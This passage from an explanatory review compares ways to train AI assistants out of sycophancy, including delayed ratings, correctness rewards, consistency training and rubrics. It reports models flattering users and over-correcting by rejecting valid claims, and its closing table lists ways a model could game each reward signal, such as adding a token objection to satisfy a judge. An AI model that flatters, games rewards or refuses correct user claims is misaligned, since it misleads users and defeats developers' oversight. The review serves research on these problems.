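| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. This is strong evidence for delaying the rating when advice has clear consequences, but weaker evidence about mirroring, because the customers had requirements rather than opinions the assistant could echo. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the model trained on delayed ratings 0.667.

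Delayed judgement works only if the rater discovers the mistake. Anthropic's study of disempowerment found that people who had adopted false beliefs mostly still rated the conversations well. Real consequences may also take months to appear, and the quality of simulated ones depends on the model that produces them. If someone asks whether to confront a sister, the simulation might show a reconciliation or a rift, depending on the model's assumptions about families. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations.

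### Rewarding correct answers and calibrated confidence

Where a question has a known answer, the developer can reward correctness directly. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), Beigi, Shen and colleagues try to stop models from giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and from adopting a user's mistake even when the model can answer correctly on its own. They argue that models often accept what a user says without reasoning about it, so they reward the reasoning as well as the answer.

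The method first searches through lines of reasoning, exploring more alternatives where the model is less certain. Each step earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer, and the whole line earns a further reward if the final answer is correct. If a step takes the model from an even split between two answers to 90% confidence in one, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a reduction of 0.53 bits. The model then trains on these lines of reasoning and their rewards.

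Beigi and colleagues report improvements in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4% across three models of about 7 billion parameters, covering both kinds of failure. The reward for the final answer is essential, because a model can also become less uncertain by settling on the wrong answer. Training requires questions with known answers, so the method can't directly teach an assistant how to respond to a quarrel or a question of political values. An assistant trained this way might stand by correct arithmetic but still side with any user who describes an argument with their landlord.

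Atwell and colleagues tried to extend the approach to uncertain questions by rewarding consistency with the model's own probabilities. In one method, they took the 600 answers that came closest to Bayes' rule when nobody had expressed an opinion, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to give the same answers when the prompt included the user's or a third person's belief. In the other, they trained the model to prefer whichever of two answers was closer to Bayes' rule.

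Both methods significantly reduced the model's departures from Bayes' rule. The extra shift towards the user fell from 1.16 in log-odds to 0.12 with the first method and 0.41 with the second. But with the first method, the shift towards a third person's belief rose from roughly zero to 0.66. The model had largely stopped treating the user's opinion as special and started to defer to opinions in general. Someone who measured only the difference between the user and the third person would have missed this general deference. Atwell and colleagues leave open whether training for consistency would make users less satisfied.

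### Training on the same question with and without an opinion

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to separate truth from opinion by writing synthetic training examples in which the correct answer didn't depend on what the user believed. Papadatos and Freedman report that training on these examples reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research, but that the improvement didn't carry over to politics or philosophy.

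Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, developed a training method that doesn't need correct answers. The model first answers a plain question, such as a multiple-choice sum. The researchers then add a cue, such as a statement that the user likes answer A, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. In a variant, they train the model to match its internal activity on the plain question instead of its words. To check that this could work, they copied the activity from the plain question into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it read the question with the cue. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%.

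Both kinds of training reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models without lowering their scores on a standard test of knowledge. Training on answers written by an older, weaker model generally worked less well. Developers can regenerate the examples whenever the model or its rules change, so the method is fairly easy to maintain.

Consistency training opposes mirroring more directly than the other signals do, because it teaches the assistant to give the same answer whatever the user believes. But if the model wrongly tells everyone that muscle turns into fat, consistency training will make it repeat the error more reliably. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) names a broader version of this risk in its title, and Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which consistency training led to misalignment in areas it hadn't targeted.

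The developer must also decide which cues the assistant should ignore. An assistant that ignored everything users say about themselves would disregard Ana's experience as an engineer and which Giants team a sports fan follows. Because users in the training examples always preferred a wrong answer, a model could learn to reject users' suggestions instead of ignoring them. A test in which users suggest the right answer would show which of these it had learned.

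### Rubrics and written principles

A developer can also write down when an assistant should correct a user and have an AI judge apply the rule. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model gives feedback on responses according to written principles, and this feedback trains the reward model. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports such methods, since explicit rules needn't inherit the biases of human raters.

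A single rule might reward a reply for accepting what is valid in the user's claim, correcting what isn't, and giving the same verdict it would give the other party. A separate score could cover tact, so that a pleasant manner can't make up for a missing correction. Rules like these take little effort to write and can cover questions about values, for example by requiring an assistant to describe a disagreement fairly.

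In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment, rubrics that favoured correction lowered inappropriate agreement by only one percentage point. Those rubrics were written to oppose values such as supportiveness, so a rubric based on whether the user's claim is valid might do better.

Such a rubric would need a judge that can recognise when a claim is false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched expert judgements on 92.9% of held-out examples. In their larger comparison with human labels, however, every error was a case where the grader wrongly flagged a response for inappropriate agreement. These errors are tolerable in an audit, but training would amplify them and could teach an assistant to challenge people who are right.

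### What the companies report

Companies have described parts of their practice, but not in enough detail to show which training signals work. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after withdrawing the GPT-4o update can keep a sycophantic model from being released, but they don't by themselves train a model to disagree when appropriate.

Anthropic reported an improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but it compared finished models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one training signal. The company's test of a reward model on disempowering replies is more informative, and suggests that a reward for being helpful, honest and harmless can offset much of users' preference for validation without rewarding correction.

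Irpan and colleagues provide the most specific evidence from Google, because they applied consistency training to one of the company's commercial models and measured the change. Their experiment shows that the method is practical for such a model, but does not show that Google uses it in the assistants it releases.

### Too much disagreement

Several attempts to reduce sycophancy have overcorrected. Beigi and colleagues cite earlier methods that made models reject correct statements from users and defend their own wrong answers. The slight rise in "wet blanket" replies from Claude Sonnet 5 may be a milder case.

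Parikh's results suggest that models can also overcorrect in a subtler way. Some recent models agreed much less often when the user added "right?" to a question, although the word is no evidence that the user's choice is wrong. If a model disagrees more because a user seeks agreement, its answer still depends on what the user wants.

Users also react badly to some kinds of disagreement. Chatbot Arena voters dislike replies that challenge valid claims, and that dislike is reasonable and useful in training. Users also gave Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant low ratings and complained that GPT-5 was cold, but these reactions are harder to interpret because the tone and the content of the replies changed together.

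If a developer keeps training on user approval, complaints about being corrected become preference data for the next model. Each release that corrects people more often will then create pressure to correct them less. Receptive wording might reduce that pressure, but the developer also has to reward accuracy enough to outweigh some bad ratings.

### The signals compared

The signals require different knowledge and fail in different ways, so a developer could combine them, for example with consistency training for opinions and rewards for correct answers on factual questions. Lamparth and colleagues' results suggest testing the combination as a whole, since correcting one part of the reward can change behaviour elsewhere.

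| Signal | What the developer needs to know | How a model could score well without disagreeing appropriately |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | Which claims are false, and whether a reply endorses them | Agree in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out contrary facts |
| Independent or expert raters | Who is competent to judge each question | Match the opinions that the raters share |
| Rebalanced preference data | Which users in the data were right | Learn which topics usually call for correction, without checking the claim |
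| Judgement after consequences | What would happen if the user followed the advice | Give advice whose costs appear after the simulation ends |
| Correct answers | The right answer to each training question | Be accurate on checkable questions and agree on all the others |
| Consistency with the model's own probabilities | The model's estimates before and after the evidence | State starting estimates that justify an agreeable answer |
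| Consistency with and without the user's opinion | Which cues should make no difference | Give everyone the same wrong or evasive answer |
| Rubrics and written principles | When correction is warranted, in terms an AI judge can apply | Add a token objection that satisfies the judge, then endorse the claim |
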